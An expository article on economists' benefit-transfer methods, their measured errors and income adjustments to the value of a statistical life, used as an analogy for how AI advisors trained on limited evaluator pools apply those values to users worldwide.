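# Applying one population's values to another: benefit transfer and the alignment of AI advisors

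## Eliciting values in one population and using them in another

Benefit transfer, also called value transfer, is the economists' practice of taking a value measured in one group of people and using it as the estimate for another group, whom nobody has asked. A government that wants to know what cleaner water is worth to the households along a river could survey them. More often, its analysts take a figure from a survey along another river and multiply it, with or without adjustment, by the number of households. The people whose values were measured are the source population, and the people the estimate is applied to are the target population. Economists usually call them the "study site" and the "policy site".

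Developers of artificial intelligence take a similar step. An AI advisor is a language model that recommends choices involving trade-offs between things such as money, health and risk. Its developers train it on the judgements of a limited group of people, and people in many other countries then ask it for advice. Nobody appears to have published a study that treats this as benefit transfer, so the parallel is an inference. The parallel is useful because economists have spent more than thirty years developing and testing ways to transfer values between populations.

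Borrowing a value is a problem because of a principle of cost-benefit analysis that economists call consumer sovereignty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) states in its guidelines for economic analysis that values should respect the preferences of individuals, not those of the analyst or policy maker. A transferred value only partly meets this requirement because it comes from individuals in a different population. It is a fair substitute only if the two populations would trade the goods on roughly the same terms.

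### How economists measure a value

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would voluntarily give up for an improvement. If a household would pay at most $20 a year for a cleaner river, its WTP is $20 a year. Dollars have no special standing in the theory, but EPA treats them as a convenient unit that lets analysts add up different benefits and compare the total with the costs.

For risks to life, economists usually report WTP as the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is WTP for a small reduction in the risk of death divided by the size of the reduction. In an example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That would mean one fewer death in the group, on average, and together they would pay $100 × 100,000, so the VSL is $10 million. The term often misleads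 newcomers because the VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price they put on the certain death of a particular person.

Economists estimate these amounts in two ways. Revealed-preference methods use what people do in markets. For instance, if a person spends $30 on a smoke detector that lowers their risk of dying in a fire by 1 in 200,000 (both figures are invented), the purchase implies a VSL of at least $6 million. Stated-preference methods use answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether residents would vote for a cleaner river if it added $50 a year to their taxes. Purchases are better evidence of a real trade-off, but they exist only where there is a related market. Surveys let the analyst ask exactly the question needed, but they are subject to hypothetical bias, meaning that people may answer differently from how they would behave if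 they had to pay.

### Why analysts borrow values

Original valuation studies are slow and expensive. In its guidelines, EPA (2024) calls it nearly impossible to run a new one for every effect of every regulation, and it most often uses benefit transfer to put a monetary value on benefits. An appendix gives the example of a policy that removes carcinogens from a suburban waste site, for which the ideal value of a statistical life (VSL) would reflect how people living nearby value a lower risk of cancer. Time and budgets rarely allow this, so analysts draw on existing estimates. The shortage of studies is worse for transfers between countries. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) observes that such transfers may run from the minority of countries with plenty of data to the majority with little.

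Demand for borrowed values grew in the United States after February 1981, when President Reagan signed an executive order requiring a benefit-cost analysis of every major new regulation. In 1992, a special issue of *Water Resources Research* examined such borrowing systematically. Its introduction, *Benefit transfer analysis* (Brookshire and Neill, 1992), defined a benefit transfer as the application of monetary values from one analysis of a nonmarket good to a different policy decision.

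Suitable source studies could be scarce. Desvousges, Naughton and Parsons (1992), in *Benefit Transfer*, describe helping EPA to value tighter pollution limits for 21 pulp and paper plants on 21 stretches of river, on a six-month regulatory timetable. On nine of the rivers the limits would have made no noticeable difference, which left twelve. The team found eight candidate studies and rejected five, some because they dealt with western waters or fee-fishing sites, others because they gave one value for many rivers together. The remaining three covered only two rivers, the Charles in Boston and the Monongahela in western Pennsylvania. Households near the Charles had an income of $23,376 in 1980 dollars, and 39 per cent had a college education. For households near the St. John in Maine, one of the twelve target rivers, the figures were $15,934 and 11 per cent. Another reason the team wanted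 similar source and target populations was that households' preferences may differ by region of the country as well as by socio-economic group.

Benefit transfer resembles a house appraisal, in which an appraiser takes the sale prices of three similar houses nearby and adjusts them for the differences. *The Benefit-Transfer Challenges*, by Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues, makes this comparison and explains that environmental transfers are harder because the goods are almost never sold in a market and each source study defines and measures what it values differently. An appraisal can also be checked if the house later sells, but there is no sale price for a cleaner river, so a bad transfer can go unnoticed unless someone carries out the local study it replaced.

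### Four transfer procedures

Analysts have four main procedures for applying one population's values to another. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* sorts them into two kinds of unit transfer, which transfer a single value, and two kinds of function transfer, which transfer an equation.

**Unadjusted unit transfer.** The analyst picks a source study, or averages a few, and uses the result as it stands:

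WTP_target = WTP_source

In an EPA example, a study found that households were willing to pay $20 each for a one-unit rise on a water quality scale. If a policy would raise quality by three units for 10,000 households elsewhere, the transferred benefit is $20 × 3 × 10,000, or $600,000. This calculation is right only if the good is the same in both places and the two populations have the same characteristics and tastes. According to the OECD, income, age and education must match, as must the physical features of the site, the size of the improvement, the supply of substitutes and the date. The OECD sees little evidence that these conditions hold in practice. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency advises against unadjusted transfer between countries with different incomes and costs of living.

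The procedure remains in official use within the United States. The EPA recommends one central value of a statistical life (VSL), $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis, regardless of the age or income of the people a regulation protects.

**Unit transfer scaled by income.** Here the analyst multiplies the source value by the ratio of the two incomes, raised to a power:

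WTP_target = WTP_source × (Y_target / Y_source)^e

Y is income per head, and e is the income elasticity of WTP, the percentage change in WTP that goes with a one per cent change in income. If the target population has half the income of the source population, the earlier $20 value falls to $10 with e = 1 and to about $14 with e = 0.5. With e = 0 it stays at $20, as in the unadjusted transfer. Economists do not agree on which value of e to use.

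The analyst now adjusts for income but assumes the populations are otherwise alike, so two households with the same income, one in each place, should have the same willingness to pay (WTP). The income data can also be a source of error. Analysts who lack local figures often use gross domestic product (GDP) per head, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency cites work from Costa Rica in which this gave wrong results because local incomes differed from the national average.

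**Function transfer.** Many source studies report an equation that relates WTP to the characteristics of the people in the sample. The analyst can keep the equation and put in the characteristics of the target population. The OECD illustrates this with a made-up function:

WTP = 3 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × age + 2.2 × education

Suppose that income is in thousands of dollars a year, age and education are in years, and WTP is in dollars per household. Let the source population have an average income of 40, an average age of 40 and 12 years of schooling, and the target population an income of 20, an age of 50 and 8 years of schooling. Then:

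- Source: 3 + (0.5 × 40) − (0.3 × 40) + (2.2 × 12) = 3 + 20 − 12 + 26.4 = $37.40
- Target: 3 + (0.5 × 20) − (0.3 × 50) + (2.2 × 8) = 3 + 10 − 15 + 17.6 = $15.60

An unadjusted transfer would have given the target population $37.40, and scaling by income with e = 1 would have given $18.70. The two populations' values differ by $21.80, of which income accounts for $10, education for $8.80 and age for $3. If the target population still had an income of 20 but were younger and better educated, with an average age of 30 and 14 years of education, the function would give $34.80, close to the source value. Scaling by income would still give $18.70, because it adjusts only for income.

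The coefficients must be the same in both populations. An extra thousand dollars of income has to add 50 cents to WTP in each, and an extra year of schooling has to add $2.20. EPA describes this as allowing for different characteristics while assuming similar tastes. The analyst also uses the same constant, 3, for both populations. The effect of anything the equation leaves out, such as religion or trust in whoever collects the money, goes into the constant or the error term, and the analyst carries it over to the target population unchanged.

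If the equation used to transfer values is nonlinear, putting in averages biases the result, so EPA advises analysts to apply it to each household in a random sample of the target population and then average the results. A linear equation can also give absurd results far from the data behind it. For example, with an income of 5, an age of 60 and 2 years of schooling, the OECD's illustrative function gives a willingness to pay of minus $8.10 for an improvement. A single study also can't estimate the effect of anything that doesn't vary within it, a weakness the Danish Environmental Protection Agency discusses at length. A survey of one lake can't show how the type of lake affects values, and by the same logic, a survey of one country can't show how the country affects them.

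**Transfer from a meta-analysis.** To get that variation, the analyst pools many studies and treats each study's result as one observation. The simplest method is to average the results, but the analyst can also fit an equation that explains why they differ. For wetlands, the OECD suggests including the type of site, the size of the change, whether respondents visit the wetland, their income, how the survey question was asked and the year. The analyst then enters the target site's values for these variables, as in function transfer.

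Transfer from pooled studies assumes that one equation holds for all the populations in the pool and for the target population. This is a weaker assumption than trusting a single study, but whether it holds depends on which populations are in the pool and what the studies recorded. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency complains that many meta-analyses mostly explain differences in survey method and lack data on respondents' incomes and social characteristics, which are needed for transfers between countries.

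A current example combines pooling with the income formula. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* pooled VSL studies from 2009 to 2023 and found an unweighted world average of $5.5 million. The countries with studies were richer than the world as a whole, and some countries had no studies, so the OECD scaled the average down to the income of the world's population. It adjusted only for income, using an elasticity of 1, and got $2.7 million. Half of the original figure thus depended on which populations researchers had happened to study.

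### How an AI advisor gets its values

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its answers, most often with some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard sequence. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a human evaluator picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that those people tend to choose score higher than those they tend to reject. They then adjust the language model until it writes answers that score well.

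Suppose someone asks whether to buy a cheap car or a more expensive one with better crash protection. One answer recommends saving the money and the other recommends the safer car. An evaluator who prefers the second answer has expressed a view about how much money a reduction in risk is worth, at least for a buyer like the one in the question. If most evaluators agree, the reward model learns to score such advice highly, and the language model learns to give it. A buyer who asks the same question in a country where incomes are a fifth of the evaluators' then gets the same advice.

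Developers now use several variants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers "direct-alignment" algorithms, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods in which an AI model supplies the feedback, such as Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles. Variants that use human comparisons still start from the preferences of the people who made those comparisons.

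Those preferences are close to what economists call stated preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes direct comparisons between options as stated preferences and traces the whole approach to rational choice theory, from which economists also derive WTP. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that large amounts of high-quality preference data can be expensive and time-consuming to collect. A developer with users in a hundred countries therefore has much the same reason as EPA to reuse existing data instead of running a new study in each.

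### Matching the procedures to the design of an advisor

Each of the four procedures has a rough counterpart among the choices open to a developer.

| Transfer procedure | What the analyst treats as the same | Closest design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted unit transfer | The good, people's characteristics and their tastes | One reward model for all users |
| Unit transfer scaled by income | Everything except income | A one-number correction, such as a lower weight on safety relative to money in poorer countries |
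| Function transfer | The effect of each characteristic on WTP | Conditioning on the user's attributes, such as age, income and country |
| Transfer from a meta-analysis | One equation for all the populations in the pool and the target | Training on pooled comparisons from many countries |

Using a single reward model for everyone resembles unadjusted transfer, except that the model scores each answer in light of the question, so a user who mentions a low income may get different advice from one who does not. The model then transfers the evaluators' opinion of what a person on a low income should do. If the user does not mention income, the advice will probably reflect the evaluators' own idea of an ordinary budget.

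The one-number correction is hard to apply to a trained model, because the model has no labelled weight on safety that a developer could multiply by a ratio of incomes. The correction works cleanly only when the advisor calculates with an explicit figure, for example when it looks up a VSL for the user's country and compares it with the cost of a safety measure.

Conditioning on attributes is the counterpart of function transfer, but the two differ in how they determine the effect of each attribute. An economist estimates from survey data how much a year of schooling adds to WTP, and other economists can check the estimate. A developer who tells a language model that the user is a 50-year-old farmer in Peru relies on whatever associations the model has learned between such people and their opinions. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier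 research as finding that giving a model a persona moves its answers in the right direction but does not reliably reproduce the group's answers. A developer could instead train the reward model on comparisons labeled with the evaluators' attributes, which would be closer to the economists' method.

Pooling data from many countries matches meta-analysis only if each comparison is labeled with where it came from. A developer can then let the reward model learn how countries differ. If the labels are missing, training blends the differences into a kind of average, as in the simplest form of meta-analysis, and gives the most weight to the evaluators who supplied the most comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that applied alignment methods typically aggregate preferences across people in this way and so overlook how much human values conflict. The OECD's global VSL suggests how much the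 weighting alone can matter.

### Where the match is loose

Most alignment data isn't measured in money. Valuation surveys can express values in dollars because researchers attach a cost to each option, vary it, and observe how support falls as the cost rises. They then divide the improvement's effect on support by the effect of a dollar of cost. Evaluators of AI answers usually see no prices. The gap between two reward scores indicates how likely people are to choose one answer over the other, but it can't be converted into dollars without further information, so the income formula can't be applied. The usual measure of transfer error, the gap between the transferred and local values as a share of the local value, also loses its meaning, although a developer can still count how often a model's choices differ from those of local people.

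Researchers can estimate a trained model's monetary values by giving it choices with prices attached. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a stated-preference survey about watersheds in which human respondents and language models voted on a tax. For a one-level change across the full study region, at a household income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's votes implied a willingness to pay (WTP) of $1,463 a year for five years, and GPT-5.6 Terra's implied $2,066. The human mean was $300. Claude Haiku 4.5's support for the tax did not fall reliably as the tax rose, so its votes yielded no WTP estimate.

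Such figures also depend heavily on wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a 2026 study that inferred willingness to pay from models' choices, found large differences between models and a wide spread across paraphrases of the questions. Removing favourable wording from the description of one feature, access to a club, halved its estimated value. An economist would hesitate to transfer an estimate that varied so much within its own study. These estimates also describe the models' values, which may differ from those of the people who trained them.

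Evaluators also answer a different question from survey respondents. WTP is what a person would give up from their own budget, but an evaluator who prefers the answer recommending the safer car does not pay for the car. Hypothetical bias is a known problem in surveys that ask people about their own money. It could well be larger when evaluators judge advice to a stranger, though that is a conjecture.

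Finally, the source population is harder to identify for an AI advisor than for a valuation study. A valuation study has a sample that readers can compare with the target population, as Desvousges and colleagues compared Boston with northern Maine. An AI advisor's values come partly from its evaluators, partly from its initial training text, and partly from the developer's instructions. Training can also add its own shift. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* found that all 18 aligned models tested had moved towards socially desirable answers, and 17 had moved towards avoiding harm. When an AI model supplies the feedback instead of people, there is no sample of respondents to compare with the users.

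## How large the errors of transfer are

Economists test benefit transfer by carrying out the local study that a transfer would normally replace. They measure WTP in two populations, often with the same questionnaire. They then use one population's result, with or without adjustments, to predict the other's, and compare the prediction with the measured value. Either population can serve as the target, so two surveys yield two tests of each procedure, and surveys at five sites yield twenty.

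### The error formula and its asymmetry

The usual measure is the gap between the two values as a percentage of the local one:

Transfer error = (WTP_transferred − WTP_target) / WTP_target × 100

Most reviews drop the sign before averaging, so that overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out.

The formula gives different errors for the same two values, depending on which population is the target. Suppose households in one town would pay $10 for cleaner water and households in another would pay $40. Transferring the $40 to the first town gives an error of (40 − 10) / 10, or 300 per cent. Transferring the $10 to the second gives (10 − 40) / 40, or 75 per cent if the sign is dropped. If both values are positive, the error from an underestimate is always below 100 per cent, while the error from an overestimate has no upper limit.

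Lindhjem and Navrud (2008), in *How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?*, list two Swedish studies of forests and tourism with values of 2,478 and 540 Norwegian kroner. Using the higher value to predict the lower gives an error of 358 per cent, and using the lower to predict the higher gives 78 per cent. When they predicted 72 forest values with a linear equation, the mean error was 770 per cent for the lowest quarter of the values and 42 per cent for the highest quarter. They attribute part of this pattern to the formula for percentage error.

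A log ratio avoids the problem:

Log error = ln(WTP_transferred / WTP_target)

For the two towns, the natural logarithm of the ratio of transferred to local value is 1.39 in one direction and −1.39 in the other, so the values differ by a factor of four either way. The reviews below use percentages, and the same percentage can stand for different factors. If the error is 39 per cent, an overestimate is 1.39 times the local value, but with an underestimate the local value is 1.64 times the transferred one. Percentages and ratios are both incomplete guides for a cost-benefit analysis because it adds up dollars, and a fourfold error on a $2 benefit may do less harm than a 20 per cent error on a $500 benefit.

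### What two reviews found

Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, analysed 1,071 errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39 per cent, but the mean was 172 per cent because a minority of transfers had extremely large errors. According to their slides on the work, they had identified 40 studies from 1990 to 2009 and excluded nine for reasons such as missing data and lack of peer review.

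They then removed outliers using a standard rule, which discards any value more than one and a half times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. This removed 146 errors, or 14 per cent. The median fell only to 33 per cent, but the mean fell to 42 per cent. The largest remaining error was 172 per cent, which happens to equal the original mean. About one transfer in seven had therefore missed by more than that. All of those must have been overestimates, with a transferred value more than 2.7 times the local one. Removing them gives a better picture of the ordinary transfer, but an analyst who has no local study to check a transfer against can't tell whether it has one of these large errors.

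*Benefit Transfer Validity and Reliability* (Rosenberger 2015), a larger review of 38 studies, reports similar medians. It separates transfers of a single value ("value transfers") from function transfers.

| Review and group of errors | Number of errors | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues, all | 1,071 | 39% | 172% | 7,496% |
| Kaul and colleagues, outliers removed | 925 | 33% | 42% | 172% |
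| Rosenberger, value transfers | 1,792 | 45% | 140% | 7,496% |
| Rosenberger, function transfers | 756 | 36% | 65% | 929% |

The two reviews overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both have the same largest error, which in Rosenberger's list comes from *How Can We Reduce the Errors from Benefits Transfer?* (Colombo and Hanley, 2008). That study valued features of farm landscapes with a choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options that differ in their features and cost. One of its main findings is that the error depends on which study site the analyst transfers from. Its 288 errors have a mean of 446 per cent and make up about half of the sum of the errors behind Rosenberger's mean for value transfers. Without them, that mean would drop from 140 per cent to about 81 per cent.

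The means are therefore a poor guide to how a careful transfer performs. An analyst who entered zero for every transferred value would have an error of 100 per cent each time, which is lower than the 140 per cent average and a good reason to distrust it. Rosenberger also warns that researchers compare some estimates "because they can be compared, not because they should", and that analysts would rarely or never use some of these transfers in practice. But many tests are easier than a real transfer, because the same team uses the same questionnaire in both places. A government analyst must usually borrow from a study that someone else designed for another purpose.

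Benefit transfer is less accurate than house appraisal, to which the previous section compared it. Boyle and colleagues cite a study of US commercial property from 1980 to 1998, in which appraisals were off by 11 per cent on average, and 89 per cent of errors were no larger than 25 per cent.

### Which transfers have smaller errors

Kaul and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each feature of a transfer adds to its error or takes away, with the other features held constant. In the estimates from their slides, with outliers removed:

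- Transfers of a value had errors 11 percentage points higher than transfers of a function.
- Transfers of a change in environmental quality had errors 25 points higher than other transfers.
- Geographical similarity went with errors 11 points lower.
- Combining data from several studies went with errors 13 points lower.

Some of these results are firmer than others. The slides also contain a nonparametric regression, which does not assume that each feature adds a fixed amount. Its results for value transfers and quality changes point in the same direction, but the differences are far larger, at 115 and 233 points. It shows almost no gain from pooling studies, and higher errors on average for geographical similarity. The published findings on both are worded more cautiously: geographical similarity matters for value transfers, and combining studies "tends to" reduce errors. The published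 paper also reports lower errors for contingent valuation than for other ways of measuring value. In contingent valuation, researchers use a survey to describe an improvement and ask people what they would pay for it.

Kaul and colleagues find larger transfer errors for changes in quality than for changes in quantity, and this difference exceeds the gain from choosing a better procedure. A hectare of protected land is at least the same unit everywhere, whereas the meaning of "cleaner water" depends on how the researcher describes and measures it. An AI advisor handles many goods of this vaguer kind, such as a safer car or a less stressful job. If the pattern carries over, which nobody has tested, borrowed values will be least reliable for those goods.

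Most studies that tried both procedures on the same data also found smaller errors with functions than with values. In Loomis's 1992 recreation test, which Rosenberger includes, the median error was 20 per cent for values and 5 per cent for functions. In Parsons and Kealy (1994), it was 50 per cent for values and 3 per cent for functions. A few studies found the reverse. Muthke and Holm-Mueller (2004), who tested national and international transfers for water quality, had median errors of 59 per cent with values and 146 per cent with functions.

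Function transfer assumes that characteristics such as income have the same effect on willingness to pay in both populations. Rosenberger counted 482 statistical tests of either this assumption or whether the whole equations are equal, and 44 per cent rejected equality. When each study, rather than each test, gets equal weight, the average rejection rate is 69 per cent. Function transfer often outperforms transferring plain values even though its main assumption is frequently false. A partly wrong adjustment can be better than none if the two populations differ mainly in things that the equation includes.

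### Transfers between countries

That condition often fails across borders. For *Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004), Ready, Navrud and colleagues ran contingent valuation surveys in five countries at the same time, asking people what they would pay to avoid specific episodes of ill health linked to air and water pollution. Transferring one country's average to another without adjustment gave an average error of 38 per cent. Adjusting for differences in health, income and other demographic measures did not improve the results, whether they scaled the values or transferred a function.

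The reason was that people in some countries consistently gave higher values than people in others, and the characteristics the surveys measured could not explain the gap. If two respondents had the same income, age and health but lived in different countries, the equation predicted the same WTP for both, and it was wrong in a consistent direction. The remaining difference could come from culture, institutions, or how people in each country understood the questions, and the surveys could not separate these. Later researchers examined the income adjustment more closely, including in a test across nine countries around the Baltic Sea.

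An average error of 38 per cent is no worse than the typical error in the reviews, which include many tests within a single country. Crossing a border therefore does not always make a transfer unreliable. Rosenberger's summary gives a mean error of 25 per cent for Rozan's (2004) comparison of air quality values in France and Germany. Kristofersson and Navrud (2007) found larger errors when they tested transfers of aquatic ecosystem values across countries, with medians of 68 per cent for value transfers and 48 per cent for function transfers.

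The countries in these tests mostly had similar incomes. Barton and Mourato (2003) tested a transfer from Portugal to Costa Rica and found errors near 100 per cent. When Barton (2002) transferred values for water quality within Costa Rica, the mean error was about 20 per cent, according to Rosenberger's summary. The comparison suggests that the larger errors came from differences between the populations rather than from difficulty with surveys in Costa Rica, although differences in what the two studies valued could explain part of the gap.

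#### Pooling studies from neighbouring countries

Lindhjem and Navrud tested whether a larger pool of studies would be more reliable than a single foreign study, using forest studies from Norway, Sweden and Finland. Conditions for transfer were favourable because the three countries have similar economies, cultures and institutions, people in all of them have the right to walk in private forests, and nearly all the studies used contingent valuation.

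The researchers picked one estimate at random from each of 26 surveys and treated it as the unknown local value. They removed the survey's other estimates, so that no survey helped to predict its own value, and then predicted the unknown value in several ways. "Similar" studies are those that valued the same type of forest programme at the same local or national scale.

| How Lindhjem and Navrud predicted the local value | Mean error | Median error |
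|---|---|---|
| Average of all other studies | 217% | 120% |
| Average of similar studies from the same country | 86% | 41% |
| Average of similar studies from all three countries | 166% | 85% |
| Meta-analysis equation with all variables | 126% | 70% |
| Meta-analysis equation with weak variables removed | 47% | 37% |
| Closest similar study from the same country, chosen with hindsight | 62% | 7% |

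Adding studies from the neighbouring countries enlarged the sample but roughly doubled the error of a simple average. Part of the increase arose because six targets had no similar domestic study and dropped out of the domestic average. But on the 20 targets where every method was available, the mean error was still 136 per cent with the foreign studies and 86 per cent without them.

The better meta-analysis equation did about as well as the domestic average at the median and avoided some of its largest errors. But Lindhjem and Navrud supplied the equations with the survey method behind each target value, such as how the question was asked and whether the survey went out by post. An analyst doing a real transfer has no local survey and must guess these settings, so the errors would be larger. Lindhjem and Navrud concluded that international meta-analysis did not, on average, beat the simple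 domestic average.

The equations also could not adjust for differences between the populations as the theory recommends, because income, age and education had no significant effect on WTP in these data and the researchers left them out. Yet three of the four equations showed significantly higher values in Sweden and Finland than in Norway. As in the European health surveys, the usual characteristics did not explain the differences between countries.

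The accuracy in the last row of the table is unattainable in practice, because picking the best study requires already knowing the local value. Still, a good match usually existed. Half the time, some domestic study came within 7 per cent of the local value, but it was hard to tell which one. Where there was no good match, even the best choice could be off by several hundred per cent.

### Three sources of error

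Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, trace transfer errors to three sources. Measurement error arises in the original studies, generalization error arises when values from one place are applied to another, and publication bias arises from which results get published. Only generalization error comes from the transfer itself, but the usual test does not separate it from the other two.

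Part of the measurement error is due to chance, because two surveys of identical populations reach different people and so give different averages. If the samples are independent and the standard errors of the two averages are s₁ and s₂, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(s₁² + s₂²). Suppose people in both populations would pay $20 on average, and each survey has a standard error of $3. The standard error of the difference is then about $4.24, or 21 per cent of the true value. A test could easily show a transfer error of that size when the true error is zero.

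Researchers' decisions also add to transfer error. In Lindhjem and Navrud's data, survey methods explained differences in willingness to pay more reliably than forest characteristics did. A transfer between two studies with different methods can therefore be wrong even if the two populations have the same values.

Noise also makes the standard statistical tests hard to interpret. Rosenberger counted 869 tests of whether the transferred and local values were equal, and 55 per cent rejected equality. A test can reject equality even when the error is modest. Barton's transfers within Costa Rica failed 88 per cent of such tests, although their typical error was only about 20 per cent. A small, imprecise survey is more likely to pass, because its wide margin of error hides real differences. Some economists prefer equivalence tests, which assume that the values differ until the data show that the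 gap is smaller than a limit set in advance.

Generalization error grows as the source and target become less alike in their people, sites or goods. Similarity is hard to judge beforehand, as the forest studies showed. The European health surveys are the clearest evidence of generalization error between populations, because researchers asked about the same illnesses at the same time and found consistent gaps between countries, which sampling noise alone would not produce.

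Some transfer error arises because analysts can borrow only the values that researchers chose to measure and journals chose to publish. Rosenberger (2015) notes that if researchers study whitewater rafting only on the most famous rivers, a transfer from their work will overvalue rafting on an ordinary one. He cites an estimate by Hoehn (2006) that using the literature on American wetlands to value a generic wetland would overstate its value fourfold. Journals also tend to prefer new methods to new estimates of value, and reviewers may favour results that are statistically significant or in line with earlier work. Rosenberger and Stanley proposed an electronic journal for publishing value estimates for their own sake.

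If researchers tend to study valuable places, that would push transferred values up. The Inter-American Development Bank, summarizing work by Kaul and colleagues, notes that transfers overestimate benefits more often than they underestimate them. The bias could be larger than the tests show, because they only use target sites that have themselves been studied.

### Errors that the test cannot detect

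The test compares one survey with another, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. Kaul and colleagues quote the median difference in that study as 35 per cent, close to the median transfer error of 39 per cent. Boyle and colleagues cite a 1986 assessment that contingent valuation was accurate to within about 50 per cent, but add that the methods have since improved a great deal.

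The two kinds of error cannot simply be added together. Suppose that people in both populations would really pay $20, but that both surveys produce answers of $27. The transfer error is zero, yet the transferred value is 35 per cent too high. More generally, if both surveys inflate WTP by the same factor k, the factor cancels out:

(k × WTP_transferred − k × WTP_target) / (k × WTP_target) = (WTP_transferred − WTP_target) / WTP_target

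If both surveys share the same bias, the reported error is the same as if neither were biased. If only one is biased, the bias appears as transfer error, or it may offset a real difference between the populations.

The same would apply to a test of an AI advisor. A developer could ask people in a new country to compare the advisor's answers and count how often their judgments matched those of the original evaluators. If people everywhere are more cautious when judging advice to strangers than when making their own choices, the two groups would agree but still misrepresent what users want. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since no one appears to have checked such a test against users' own decisions.

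According to the Inter-American Development Bank, the studies reviewed by Kaul and colleagues are mostly from the United States and Europe, so their median error of 39 per cent mainly describes transfers within and between rich populations. There is much less evidence on transfers from rich countries to poorer ones, and the error for Portugal and Costa Rica is larger than the median. An advisor trained on evaluators in a few rich countries and used worldwide would often be making this less-tested kind of transfer.

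## Adjusting a value for income

Analysts who transfer the value of a lower risk of death from a rich country to a poorer one usually adjust only for income, so the result depends on the income elasticity, e. The choice of e hardly matters when the two countries' incomes are close, but when one is twenty times the other, raising e from 0.5 to 1.5 divides the transferred value by twenty.

### The OECD's estimate

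Economists estimate e by taking logarithms of the formula for scaling by income, which turns it into a straight line:

ln(VSL) = a + e × ln(income)

Here a is a constant and e is the slope. Suppose, in an invented example, that people with an income of $60,000 have a VSL of $8 million and people with an income of $15,000 have a VSL of $1 million. The VSL falls by a factor of eight while income falls by a factor of four, so e = ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5. When they have many studies, economists fit the line by regression.

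The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of its 2025 report on mortality risk, presents such a regression for 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, using GDP per head as the measure of income. The slope was 1.11, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.55. It changed little when the analysts controlled for the valuation method and the age of the data (1.02) or compared only estimates from the same year (1.14).

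These figures mainly reflect differences between countries. To see how the VSL changes as one country grows richer, the OECD gave each country its own constant, so that only changes within countries could determine the slope. The estimated slope was 1.62, with an interval from −1.54 to 4.79, which is too wide to use. Eighteen of the 49 countries contributed nothing to the estimate because they had data at only one income level.

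The OECD also ran the regression separately for richer and poorer countries. Among low- and middle-income countries, the slope was between 1.16 and 2.14, depending on the model. Among high-income countries it ranged from −0.6 to 1.5, which gives little guidance.

The next chapter, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises using an elasticity of 1 and then testing how much the result changes with an elasticity of 0.5 for high-income target countries or 1.5 for low- and middle-income ones. The test value lowers Luxembourg's VSL from $19.2 million to $12.1 million and Tanzania's from about $240,000 to $127,000.

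VSL does not always vary in line with income. The OECD recommends a VSL of $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union, although income per head is much higher in the United States.

### Why estimates of the elasticity differ

In *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, Hammitt and Robinson (2011) reviewed five ways of estimating the elasticity. Several use wage-risk studies, which infer the VSL from the extra pay workers receive in more dangerous jobs.

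| What economists compare | Typical elasticities in Hammitt and Robinson's review |
|---|---|
| Richer and poorer respondents to one survey, in high-income countries | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Results pooled from many studies, mostly of wages | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| One population as it grows richer | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| Mexico and the United States | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| US workers at different points in the wage distribution | 2.2 for the lowest paid, 1.2 for the highest paid |

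Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Four early meta-analyses of wages produced elasticities from 0.46 to 1.66. When the economists Viscusi and Aldy applied selected models from all four to a single set of studies, the range narrowed to 0.51–0.61.

Other things also change as people grow richer. In Taiwan, income per head rose by a factor of about 2.5 between 1982 and 1997, and the rate of fatal accidents at work halved. If higher income explains the whole rise in the VSL, the elasticity was between 2 and 3. But workers may also have become less willing to accept danger for reasons unrelated to income. The OECD describes a later analysis of the Taiwanese data that accounted for workers choosing their combination of pay and risk, and found a lower elasticity of between 0.65 and 0.91. Surveys repeated over time also give different results, implying an elasticity of 3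 in China between 2005 and 2016 and about 0.77 in the Czech Republic over five years.

There may also be no single elasticity that applies at every income. Hammitt and Robinson think it probably falls as income rises, which would explain why surveys in rich countries give low figures and comparisons with poorer countries give high ones. The results for US workers fit this pattern, but even workers at the tenth percentile earned about $20,300 a year, far above the average income in a poor country.

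The right elasticity also depends on whether the transfer is between countries or within one. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 1,145 stated-preference estimates from 27 countries. The elasticity was 1.05 with income as the only explanatory variable, and 0.71 after they controlled for respondents' age and the size and type of the risk. For transfers between countries, they recommend estimates without these controls, which also capture the effects of unmeasured factors that vary with income. Many of those factors stay the same within one country, so there they prefer estimates with the controls. By this reasoning, an AI advisor would need a smaller correction for a poor user in a rich country than for a user with the same income in a poor country.

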